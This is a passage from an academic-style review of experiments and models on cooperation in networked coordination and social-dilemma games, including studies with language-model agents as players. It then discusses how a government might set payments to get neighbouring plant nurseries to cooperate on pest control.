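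The students did not consistently choose the better reply. If they had, and the first cooperators were scattered at random, cooperation would have fallen to about 47% with two neighbours and 36% with four in the second round. Instead, many kept cooperating when half their neighbours had played safe. They did so less often in the last ten rounds than in the first ten, so a longer game might have ended with less cooperation.

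Another weakness in the comparison of degrees is that the circles with four neighbours also had twice as many students. The students did not know this, but lapses can start in more places in a larger circle.

### The cost of a mistake

Under both payoff rules, a student with two neighbours does better by cooperating only if both neighbours cooperate. Yet cooperation on the circle was 72% when students earned the average payoff and 25% when they earned the lowest. A student who mistakenly cooperates when one neighbour cooperates and the other plays safe loses 20 under the average rule and 50 under the lowest-payoff rule.

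Everyone at the border between a block of cooperation and a block of safe play has one neighbour of each kind. Under the average rule, students there who had cooperated switched to the safe action 20% of the time, and those who had played safe switched to cooperation 18% of the time, so the border would hardly move. Under the lowest-payoff rule, the figures were 35% and 13%, so blocks of safe play would grow. In the pest-control model, too, managers copied lapses less often when ignoring them cost little.

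The groups of three had the same degree as the circles of eight but cooperated more. *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) had already reported this contrast for the lowest-payoff rule. Seven of the eight groups of three quickly settled on cooperation, while all eight circles reached the safe equilibrium at some point. In a group of three, a student's two neighbours respond only to that student and to each other, whereas on a circle each neighbour responds to the student and to someone the student does not interact with. Under the average rule, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

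The arrangement of links mattered on larger networks too. Students on a grid cooperated much less than students on a circle, although both had four neighbours, groups of 16 and identical instructions. The calculations for spreading blocks predict the opposite. At this level of difficulty, a block of safe play can spread along a circle but not across a grid, where a cooperator next to a straight front has only one neighbour who plays safe. But a threshold for a single block is a poor guide when a group starts evenly divided, and about half the students on the grid played safe in the first round. If they were scattered at random, about 70% of the cooperators already had two or more neighbours who played safe, enough to make switching to safe play the better reply.

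### When each cooperating neighbour adds a benefit

*Social Network Effects on Coordination* (Zhang and Bolton, 2012) reports an experiment in which extra neighbours helped cooperation. Cooperating was like buying a phone whose video calls work only with the same model. A person who cooperated paid a fixed cost of 100 or 130 and received 80 for each neighbour who also cooperated, while doing nothing earned zero. Two cooperating neighbours cover either cost, however many other neighbours the person has, so the game is close to the number rule.

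A person who expects each of k neighbours to cooperate with probability q needs an extra payment equal to the cost minus 80kq in order to cooperate. If the cost is 130 and q is 50%, the payment is 50 with two neighbours and 10 with three. Without a payment, someone with two neighbours must think each is at least 81% likely to cooperate, while someone with three needs only 54%. At a cost of 100, these minimums are 63% and 42%.

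The 160 participants, mostly students at Penn State, played for 20 rounds in groups of eight. In the denser networks, half the participants had three neighbours and the rest had two, for an average of 2.5. In the sparser networks, a quarter had three and the rest had two, for an average of 2.25. Participants knew how many neighbours they had and how common each number was among potential neighbours. Their neighbours changed at random every round.

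In the denser networks, more than 90% of participants cooperated in every round, compared with roughly 50% to 70% in the sparser ones, even though the average degree differed only slightly. Within the sparser networks, the odds of cooperating were higher for participants with three neighbours than for those with two, by a factor of 8.6 at the lower cost and 4.7 at the higher cost.

People's own number of neighbours cannot explain the whole effect. In the denser networks, even people with two neighbours cooperated about 95% of the time, though their own position was the same as in the sparser networks. They seem to have expected their neighbours to cooperate more. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all four versions of the game, including those with sparser networks. Both patterns agree with the results of Galeotti and colleagues, on whose model Zhang and Bolton based their predictions.

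Lowering the cost from 130 to 100, which is equivalent to a payment of 30, had no significant effect on overall cooperation. In the denser networks, cooperation had almost no room to rise. In the sparser ones, a moderate effect of the payment could easily have gone undetected, because each version had only five groups and these varied widely at the higher cost. Average cooperation was 44% in one group and 21% in another, while in the other three, participants with three neighbours always cooperated.

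Because neighbours changed every round, no block of cooperators could form. The experiment therefore tests how the number of neighbours affects beliefs, but does not test whether local or random links sustain cooperation better.

### Local and random links with the same degree

Other experiments keep the average number of neighbours constant and rearrange the links. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, placed 18 people on a ring, a small-world network or a random network, with four neighbours each on average. People chose the payoff-dominant action most of the time on all three networks, and significantly more often on the small-world network than on the other two.

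Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) doubt in *Coordination on Networks* that this difference is real. The three networks had only ten runs between them, most runs began with high cooperation, and the gaps were small. People within a run also influence one another, so hundreds of choices in one run provide much less evidence than as many independent choices.

Antonioni and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 80 people in four sessions of 20. Everyone had five neighbours. In one kind of network, people belonged to groups of five in which everyone was linked to everyone else, and each person had one link outside the group. In the other kind, the links were random. On average, 60% of the pairs of a person's neighbours were linked to each other in the grouped networks, and 15% in the random ones. In each session, people played on two networks of each kind for 30 rounds.

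Cooperating was the better reply if at least two thirds of a person's neighbours cooperated, which meant at least four of the five. Under that rule, each of the groups of five could stay with either action, whatever people outside it did. Simulations of better replies, starting with 85% cooperators, predicted a gap in cooperation of about 31 percentage points between the two networks. The participants also started at around 85% cooperation, but they cooperated about equally often on both networks.

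Participants' behaviour changed gradually with the share of cooperating neighbours, instead of switching at two thirds. When Antonioni and colleagues put this behaviour into their simulations, the predicted gap disappeared, so the error came from the rule for revising actions. A few groups did resist the majority. In two of the eight clustered networks, some groups of five ended up cooperating and others playing safe.

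High initial cooperation limits what this experiment can show, because the network can make little difference when almost everyone cooperates from the start. An experiment by Frey, Corten and Buskens, which Antonioni and colleagues review, has the same problem. It used networks of only six people, and most groups reached the better equilibrium whatever the network.

Changing the payoffs can remove this ceiling. Antonioni and colleagues describe another experiment that compared circles of eight with well-mixed groups under three sets of payoffs. Circles ended in the safe equilibrium more often than mixed groups did, especially when the payoffs made cooperation riskier. Many circles still settled on cooperation, unlike the circles in Keser and colleagues' experiment. A network effect measured at one level of incentive may therefore be absent at another.

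Tests also need to separate the effect of network size from that of the number of neighbours, which comparing pairs with large groups cannot do. Banerjee, Kwasnica and Shortle (2011) designed an experiment on the agglomeration bonus, a payment that rewards neighbouring landowners for coordinating how they use their land. They placed participants in circles of 6 or 12 and gave everyone two neighbours, so any difference between the circles would be an effect of size.

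*Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which network size and the number of local links varied together. Participants shared the same goal, but each had only noisy, local information about which action was correct. They agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local links and unevenly distributed information, where mistaken beliefs survived in small pockets. Participants had to work out which action was best, whereas nursery managers know that mutual cooperation pays more and are unsure only whether others will cooperate.

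Whether a person has an odd or even number of neighbours can also matter. *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (Broere, Buskens and colleagues, 2019) studied 240 people in a game where everyone wants to match their neighbours but people prefer different actions. The number of neighbours a person had, and whether that number was even, both helped to predict what the person did. Only an even number of neighbours can split equally. Buskens and Snijders's simulations of the stag hunt had also shown a difference between odd and even numbers of neighbours.

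### People in social dilemmas

The number of neighbours, k, has a different role in the prisoner's dilemma, where the copying models favour cooperation if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds k. Rand and co-authors (2014) tested this condition directly in an experiment with people. Gracia-Lázaro and co-authors (2012) instead kept the payoffs constant and changed the network.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2012 experiment. One network was a lattice of 625 people with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 people with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. For each neighbour, a person earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

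The choice of network made little difference. People cooperated 36.8% of the time on the lattice and 40.5% on the network with unequal degrees. Some theory had predicted a large gap. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) summarises an influential argument by Santos and Pacheco that agents with very many links amplify cooperation and stabilise it across a population.

The ratio could affect cooperation even if the shape of the network does not. With one set of payoffs, two networks can easily give similar results even if a different ratio would change the outcome on both. To find a threshold, an experiment must compare cases on both sides of it, as Rand and co-authors set out to do.

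The two findings also depend on how people decide. The 2012 payoffs do not give a single ratio of benefit to cost, because defecting earns 3 more than cooperating against a cooperator but nothing more against a defector. Weighting both actions equally, a neighbour's cooperation raises a player's payoff by 8.5 on average and the player's own cooperation lowers it by 1.5, a ratio of 5.7. This is above the lattice's degree of 4, so death-birth copying would favour cooperation there, but people cooperated in far fewer than half of their choices.

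Participants decided whether to cooperate based on how many neighbours had just cooperated and what they themselves had just done, rather than simply copying successful neighbours. In the theory, well-connected agents promote cooperation because they earn a lot and others copy them. That process does not work among people who do not copy high earners. A higher ratio could still make more of them willing to cooperate in the first place.

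In a second part of the experiment, the links changed at random each round, but each person kept the same number of neighbours. Cooperation averaged 29.2% with the lattice's degrees and 32.2% with unequal degrees. This was about eight percentage points lower than with fixed links, a larger gap than the one between the two networks. Even so, the original study found no evidence that cooperators survived by clustering together.

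In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) also found little effect of network type. They had 24 people play a public goods game on each of five networks. They expected conditional cooperators to do better in highly clustered networks, but according to Antonioni and colleagues, the average contribution did not differ significantly between networks.

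### Language models in place of people

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the 2012 experiment with language models in place of human participants, using the same networks and payoffs. They gave each model a written description of the game and of its neighbours' last choices. They called the actions "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

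They first tested nine models on the lattice of 625 agents: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, an altered version of each, Llama 4, DeepSeek LLM in two sizes, Qwen3 and SmolLM. Levels of cooperation differed widely among the models. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so they used it for the rest of the study.

| | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
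| Lattice, fixed links | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Unequal degrees, fixed links | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing links | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Unequal degrees, changing links | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of how often individuals cooperated. In both the human groups and the groups of models, cooperation started higher, fell and then levelled off, and the two fixed networks gave similar results. But individual models varied much less than individual people in how often they cooperated, except on the fixed network with unequal degrees.

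On the lattice, models that had just defected also responded to additional cooperating neighbours in the opposite way from people. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the models with agents that chose at random, some of the group results came closer to the human data, but the models' decision rules still differed from people's.

Llama 4's resemblance to people at group level is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the model for its closeness to the human average on the lattice. The resemblance also does not show that the model would respond to a payment as people do, since two populations can cooperate equally often at one payoff and respond quite differently when it changes. Each model saw payoffs divided by its number of neighbours, which hid the larger total stakes of well-connected agents.

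### Do shortcuts weaken cooperation among models?

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) reports that random links do harm cooperation among language models. The main experiments used 50 copies of Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and gave each copy one of 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Agents had about four neighbours on average in every network. In a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds, both agents cooperated on 48% of links in a network where every agent had exactly four neighbours. The share was 46% in a small-world network with 10% of links moved, and 37% with half moved. It was 42% in a scale-free network.

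In a stag hunt, the corresponding levels of cooperation were 59%, 56%, 52% and 51%. This stag hunt was fairly easy, since cooperating was the better choice if the other agent had more than a one-in-three chance of cooperating. The threshold for nurseries is also one in three when the payment is 2.67.

The network measurements do not fully support Qiu's argument that regular networks protect clusters of cooperators, while shortcuts expose them to distant defectors. A ring of 50 agents, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, has a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and an average path length of 6.6. Qiu's "regular" network had values of 0.09 and 3.0, so its links were mostly random. The small-world network with few moved links had more clustering (0.34) and longer paths (3.6) than the "regular" one, but slightly less cooperation.

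Unequal degrees are another possible explanation. Everyone had the same degree on the regular network, moving links made degrees unequal, and the scale-free network had the largest differences. Cooperation fell as degrees became more unequal in the stag hunt and in two of the three sets of prisoner's dilemma runs. But these sets used different random networks and personality assignments, and cooperation on the regular network alone varied from 48% to 65% between them, more than it varied between networks within any one set.

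The other two models Qiu tested, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, cooperated much less. Moving links lowered cooperation by about one percentage point for each, and Gemma 3 cooperated most on the scale-free network.

Qiu's agents also chose an action separately for each neighbour, so an agent could keep cooperating with the others when one neighbour did not cooperate. The network affected an agent's choice mainly through a line of text stating the share of its neighbours who had cooperated. When Qiu removed that line, mutual cooperation fell to about 24% on every network. These results show how models react to information about a neighbourhood. We cannot use them to test the thresholds for nurseries, because a nursery must choose one action for all its neighbours.

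The personalities of the best-connected agents affected cooperation more than the network did. When Qiu gave the best-connected tenth of agents on a scale-free network a cooperative personality, mutual cooperation rose from 44% to 68%. Giving the same agents a more competitive personality reduced it to 28%.

### Being told that messages reach only neighbours

Information about the network can change how language models behave even when the payoffs and everyone's ability to affect one another stay the same. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) studied groups of four models playing a stag hunt. Everyone earned 10 if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, those who hunted the stag earned nothing and those who hunted a hare earned 3. Before choosing, each model sent the others a non-binding one-word message.

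In this weakest-link game with three neighbours, hunting the stag is worthwhile if the chance that all three neighbours hunt it is above 30%. If a model estimates each neighbour's choice independently, its estimate for each must therefore be at least 67% for hunting to be worthwhile.

In the main experiment, the four players were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Other groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. El Mir and colleagues varied whose messages each model could see: everyone's, only those of its two neighbours on a ring, or only those passing to or from one central model on a star. The instructions described this limit in one version and did not mention it in the other. Each case had 20 trials of five rounds.

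| Messages visible | All four cooperated, limit described | All four cooperated, limit not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| To or from the centre (star) | 0% | 80% |

With the same loss of messages on the ring, groups almost never cooperated in one version and always cooperated in the other. El Mir and colleagues suggest that a model told about hidden messages starts to treat the unseen players' intentions as uncertain. Under a unanimity rule, doubt about one player is enough to make the safe action attractive.

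On the ring with the limit described, Llama and Qwen still hunted the stag 67% and 59% of the time, but Mixtral and DeepSeek did so only 7% and 8% of the time. Because each group contained all four models, the caution of Mixtral and DeepSeek determined the result for the whole group.

The two versions differed in more than disclosure. The instructions that described the limit also told the models to consider what unseen players might have said, and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version left out the number of players and hid the past actions of players whose messages a model could not see. Even when all messages were visible, group cooperation was 70% with one set of instructions and 100% with the other. The wording therefore had a substantial effect of its own, so the fall from 70% to 5% may not be due to disclosure alone.

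The ring and star in this experiment determined which models received messages from which others. Every model's payoff still depended on all three others, so the degree in the weakest-link formula was three throughout. A fall in cooperation on the ring is therefore evidence about communication and does not measure the effect of having two neighbours instead of three.

### What changed along with degree

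Few of these experiments vary the number of neighbours, and those that do usually vary something else as well.

| Experiment | Neighbours | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Van Huyck and colleagues | One in pairs, many in large groups | Size of the group |
| Berninghaus and colleagues, circles | 2 or 4 | Circles of 8 or 16 |
| Zhang and Bolton | 2.25 or 2.5 on average | Slightly more variation in degree |
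| Keser and colleagues | 2 | Size of the group and overlap of neighbourhoods |
| Cassar | 4 on average | Arrangement of links |
| Antonioni and colleagues | 5 | Clustering |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2 | Size of the circle |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | 4, or from 2 to 16 | Arrangement of links and variation in degree |
| Qiu | About 4 on average | Arrangement of links and variation in degree |
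| El Mir and colleagues | 3 | Visible messages and instructions |

Zhang and Bolton come closest to changing only the average degree, but they changed it by only a quarter of a neighbour and gave players new neighbours every round. Most of the coordination experiments also used a single set of payoffs for each rule, so they can show how often cooperation survived at one incentive, but not the smallest incentive at which it survives.

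A direct test could place 24 people on a ring and link each of them to their nearest 2, 4 or 8 neighbours, with the links fixed throughout. Separate groups would play under the weakest-link, share and number rules at several payments. Before playing, participants would estimate how likely each neighbour is to cooperate, which would give the q in the formulas. Researchers could then compare the individual threshold with the payment at which each person starts to cooperate, and the survival threshold with the payment at which most groups keep cooperating.

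## Setting the incentive and deciding whom to pay

Under the weakest-link rule, a nursery with five neighbours needs a larger payment than one with two. A government that offers every nursery the same amount will therefore overpay most of them or fail to persuade those with the most neighbours.

### A uniform payment or one that rises with degree

We can work out the cost of each choice for the ring of 256 nurseries with 128 added random links. Each nursery has two local links and, on average, one random link, so its degree is 2 plus an approximately Poisson number with mean 1. If managers think each neighbour is 80% likely to cooperate, a nursery with k links needs a payment of 6 − 10(0.8)^k.

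| Links | Share of nurseries | Payment needed | Share × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 36.8% | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 18.4% | 1.90 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 6.1% | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| 6 or more | 1.9% | 3.38 or more | 0.07 |

The last column adds up to 0.91, the average cost of paying each nursery its own threshold. A uniform payment of 2.72 is enough for nurseries with up to five links, but it costs three times as much and is still too little for the 2% with six or more.

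Other payoff rules require different payment schedules. Under the share rule, every nursery needs the same payment, unless costs grow with each link, when the payment should be proportional to degree. Under the number rule, the payment should fall as degree rises. If wary managers (q = 0.3) need two cooperating neighbours, a uniform payment must be 5.10 to persuade everyone, while the individual thresholds average 3.83.

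### Why the cheaper scheme may fail

The calculation assumes 80% trust, but managers' trust depends on whom the government pays and how much. Suppose managers make errors as in the pest-control model, with λ = 1. A manager whose payment exactly equals the threshold is indifferent and cooperates only half the time, so the neighbours' trust soon falls below 80%. To make managers cooperate 80% of the time, the government must pay 1.39 (ln 4) above each threshold, which raises the average offer from 0.91 to 2.15.

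Even with these payments, cooperation is at a tipping point. A nursery with two links now gets 0.99. If its manager's trust in each neighbour falls to 75%, the manager cooperates only 65% of the time, which lowers the neighbours' trust. If trust rises to 85%, the manager cooperates 90% of the time, and trust keeps growing.

A uniform payment also gives some protection against lapses. Suppose managers make no errors, have a memory of τ = 1, and see one neighbour lapse after a long perfect record. Their trust in that neighbour falls to 37%. Even if all the other neighbours are fully reliable, a manager now needs 2.32 to keep cooperating, however many links the nursery has. The uniform payment of 2.72 is enough. With individual payments, the 92% of nurseries with up to four links get at most 1.90, so their managers stop cooperating.

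The government should therefore simulate both schemes on the actual network before choosing. It could start with the individual payments and raise them all by the same amount until cooperation survives. It could then compare the total with the cost of the smallest uniform payment that works in the same simulations.

### Choosing whom to pay

If cooperation can spread, the government may need to pay only some agents. Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*, simulated a single round of payments to chosen agents, who could later change their minds. An agent with k neighbours, none of whom has adopted the new behaviour, needs a payment of

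ωk − d,

where ω is the influence of each neighbour and d is the agent's own preference for the new behaviour. With ω = 0.5 and d = 1, an agent with 10 neighbours needs 4, and one with 100 needs 49. Once the payment ends, the first agent keeps the new behaviour only if more than 4 neighbours have adopted it, and the second only if more than 49 have. Well-connected agents can influence more people, but they cost more and face more pressure to switch back.

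Mittal and colleagues looked for the cheapest way for a government to get 90% of 1,000 agents on scale-free networks to adopt a new behaviour. Paying the agents who already leaned towards the behaviour was cheapest in most of the cases tested. If the government knew only the network, it did best to pay well-connected agents when resistance was high and poorly connected ones when it was low. Results were similar on 74 real friendship networks. When agents could not switch back, paying well-connected agents was cheapest in more cases.

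These results depend on costs that grow with each link. When Mittal and colleagues divided each neighbour's influence by the agent's degree, as the share rule does, well-connected agents no longer cost more, and paying them produced the most spread per unit of money spent. Individual payments also give people a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, a problem that a flat payment avoids.

Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020) prove in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games* that finding the smallest group whose cooperation would lead everyone else to cooperate is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their step-by-step search does better than choosing the most central agents.

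In *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017) study agents who copy their highest-earning neighbour in coordination games. They prove that if such a network has settled, offering a reward never makes anyone stop cooperating, and the final outcome does not depend on the order in which agents revise. The smallest uniform reward needed can then be found by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and discarding half. Ten simulations are enough to search about 1,000 possible rewards.

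For individual rewards, the paper's method repeatedly pays the agent who adds the most cooperation per unit of reward. On 500 networks of 20 agents, it needed an average total of 0.064, compared with 0.063 for the best possible choice, 0.066 for paying the best-connected agents first and 0.086 for paying agents at random. Denser networks needed much smaller rewards, but the model adds the reward to the payoff from every link, so a smaller reward does not always mean that less is paid out overall. All links joined agents within a fixed distance of each other, so the simulations do not show the effect of random links.

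If all agents copy others and none cooperates, no reward will work, because there is no cooperator to copy. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) proves that a large enough reward will work if at least one agent chooses the better reply instead of copying. A government dealing with nurseries that copy one another may therefore have to set up a demonstration nursery first.

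### Changing the links instead

A government can also pay nurseries to cut or add links. If a manager's beliefs stay the same, cutting a random link lowers the individual threshold under the weakest-link rule, and adding one lowers it under the number rule. Neither change affects the threshold under the share rule.

Under the weakest-link rule, cutting a link makes most sense when one neighbour is known never to cooperate. A nursery with one such neighbour and four others that it thinks are each 80% likely to cooperate needs a payment of 6. Without the link it needs 1.90, so cutting the link is cheaper than paying the extra 4.10 if the trade is worth less than that a round to the two nurseries together. Cutting an ordinary link between a nursery with five neighbours and one with three saves only 1.70.

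Under the number rule, adding a link between two wary nurseries with two neighbours each saves 1.26 at each end, so the link is worthwhile if maintaining it costs less than 2.52 a round. Under the share rule, the effect of a link depends on whom it joins. At the edge of a cooperating block, removing a random link to an idle nursery lowers the payment needed, while removing a link to a cooperator raises it.

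Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, ask more generally whether a planner with a fixed budget should subsidise agents' effort or their links. In their model, agents choose how much effort to make and how much to invest in each link, and effort is more productive when linked agents also make an effort. The answer depends on s, the value a link has to an agent when nobody makes any effort. If s is zero or positive, the planner should not subsidise the link. If s is negative and the planner is paying two linked agents for their effort, it should subsidise their link as well.

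The reason is that both subsidies set off the same chain of responses. A stronger link makes both agents' effort more productive, just as small effort subsidies to both would. The benefits can therefore be matched exactly, which leaves only the costs to compare. For a small increase, the link subsidy costs more than the matching effort subsidies by

2(s + current link subsidies)/f,

where f measures how steeply the cost of investing in the link rises. When s is at least zero, this is never negative, so paying for effort is cheaper and the links grow by themselves. The sign does not depend on f, so links that are cheap to form still need no subsidy.

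The result reverses if agents form links for unrelated reasons, as when students choose friends without thinking about their grades. Dasaratha and Shah prove that the planner should then subsidise only links if effort spreads strongly enough through the network. Their proof covers a limiting case in which the budget must shrink towards zero.

In the model, a neighbour who makes no effort does no harm. This is also true under the number rule, but not under the weakest-link rule. The theory can help a government decide whether to subsidise a shared pest-monitoring scheme, but not whether to encourage trade that could spread a pest.

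### Rewards that backfire

In a prisoner's dilemma, rewarding cooperators can reduce cooperation. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) simulated 5,000 agents on scale-free networks with an average of four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned 1.8 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Each agent copied its highest-earning neighbour. An outside institution added a reward to cooperators' payoffs, depending on the overall share of cooperators, the share among an agent's neighbours, or the agent's degree.

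On networks with little clustering, paying every cooperator 5 whenever cooperation was at or below 80% could make cooperation rise and fall repeatedly. Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, explain that such rewards help cooperators survive among defectors but are too small to convert the defectors, who go on exploiting them. Many of the cycles ended in full cooperation after about 250 rounds, but by then the institution had spent a great deal.

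Rewarding only the best-connected cooperators did little on these networks. Cooperators already held most of the well-connected positions, and the remaining defectors survived around poorly connected agents. On highly clustered networks, small rewards were often enough. When agents instead copied a random neighbour with a probability that depended on payoffs, badly chosen rewards could reduce cooperation on both kinds of network. Even then, the cheapest successful schemes cost at most a tenth as much on the clustered networks as on the others.

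A government need not worry about these cycles in the nursery stag hunt. Cooperators there do not make idle nurseries richer, so Riehl and colleagues' argument applies on a settled network, and a steady reward cannot make anyone stop cooperating. The study also tested only scale-free networks, so it does not show whether a small-world network would produce cycles.

### Combining rewards and fines

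*Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (Wang, Cao and Chen, 2023) includes small-world networks. In its prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs c per neighbour. An institution divides an incentive u between rewarding cooperators and fining defectors. Only the total, u, affects behaviour, and cooperation takes over if u is greater than c.

The cheapest incentive u is 2c, whatever the number of neighbours. Cooperation grows at a speed proportional to u − c, and the study measures cost as the square of spending at each moment. The total cost is therefore proportional to u²/(u − c), which is lowest at u = 2c. The factor of two depends on this measure, because if cost were proportional to spending, a larger incentive paid for a shorter time would always be cheaper.

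The best split between rewards and fines depends on how many agents cooperate at the start, because rewards are cheap when there are few cooperators and fines are cheap when there are few defectors. For a target of 90% cooperation, the study's cost formula gives these shares.

| Cooperators at the start | Share of the incentive given as reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 13% |
| About 24% or more | 0% |

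The theory covers well-mixed populations and regular networks. Simulations, with 200 runs in each case, gave the same pattern on scale-free networks, random networks, and small-world networks with 10% of links moved.

Two other studies show that these results depend on the model. According to *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026), a reward just above c may not be enough if agents misjudge payoffs, because a state of partial cooperation can appear. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, found that rewards produced more coordination than fines at every budget they tried. They modelled a well-mixed population of firms that gained by choosing different technologies, so the result may not hold for nurseries that gain by doing the same thing.

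### When a payment can stop

A temporary payment must be above the spread threshold for cooperation to take hold. Cooperation will then outlast the payment if the survival threshold is zero or below. If the survival threshold is above zero, the government can reduce the payment to that level but must keep paying it.

| Case | Spread threshold | Survival threshold | Can the payment stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
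| Share rule, fully linked, from 20% cooperators | 4 | −2 | Yes |
| Share rule, random network, k = 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Share rule, random network, k = 8 | 4.75 | −2.75 | Yes |
| Share rule, ring | 1 | 1 | No |
| Weakest link, ring, no errors or memory | 6 | 6 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, better replies | 6 | 6 | No |

On random networks under the share rule, extra neighbours make cooperation more expensive to start but harder to disrupt afterwards. With four neighbours and no payment, a nursery cooperates only if at least three of them do, so stopping the payment too early can undo the progress. In the fully linked population, the government can stop paying once more than 60% cooperate.

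A lower payment per round can lead to a higher total cost. Suppose 1,000 nurseries have four neighbours each and follow the share rule. On a random network, a payment of 3.5 gets every nursery to cooperate in fewer than ten rounds, so the total is below 35,000. On a ring, a payment of 1 takes about 500 rounds, and paying every cooperator throughout costs about 250,000.

On the ring, though, only nurseries at the edge of the cooperating block need a payment. Each needs it for about two rounds, until the next nursery has joined and three of its four neighbours cooperate. Moving the payment along with the edge would reduce the total to about 2,000, if managers make no errors. The government would then have to watch for nurseries that stop cooperating, because two adjacent ones can start a new decline.

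*Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) develops this idea for the prisoner's dilemma, setting each agent's incentive over time according to the network and the current state of cooperation. In simulations, different networks needed different sequences of payments, but all reached full cooperation.

Binding commitments can sometimes replace payments. *On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design* (Pan, 2024) studies players who commit in stages and can see earlier commitments. Under the weakest-link rule, one nursery on a ring of 256 could commit first, followed by the one opposite, then the two halfway between them, and so on. The last nurseries to decide would each have two committed neighbours and would gain by joining. Managers who foresee this have reason to commit earlier, so everyone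 can join within nine rounds without a payment. Adding random links can only increase the number of rounds needed, and a fully linked group would have to commit one nursery at a time.
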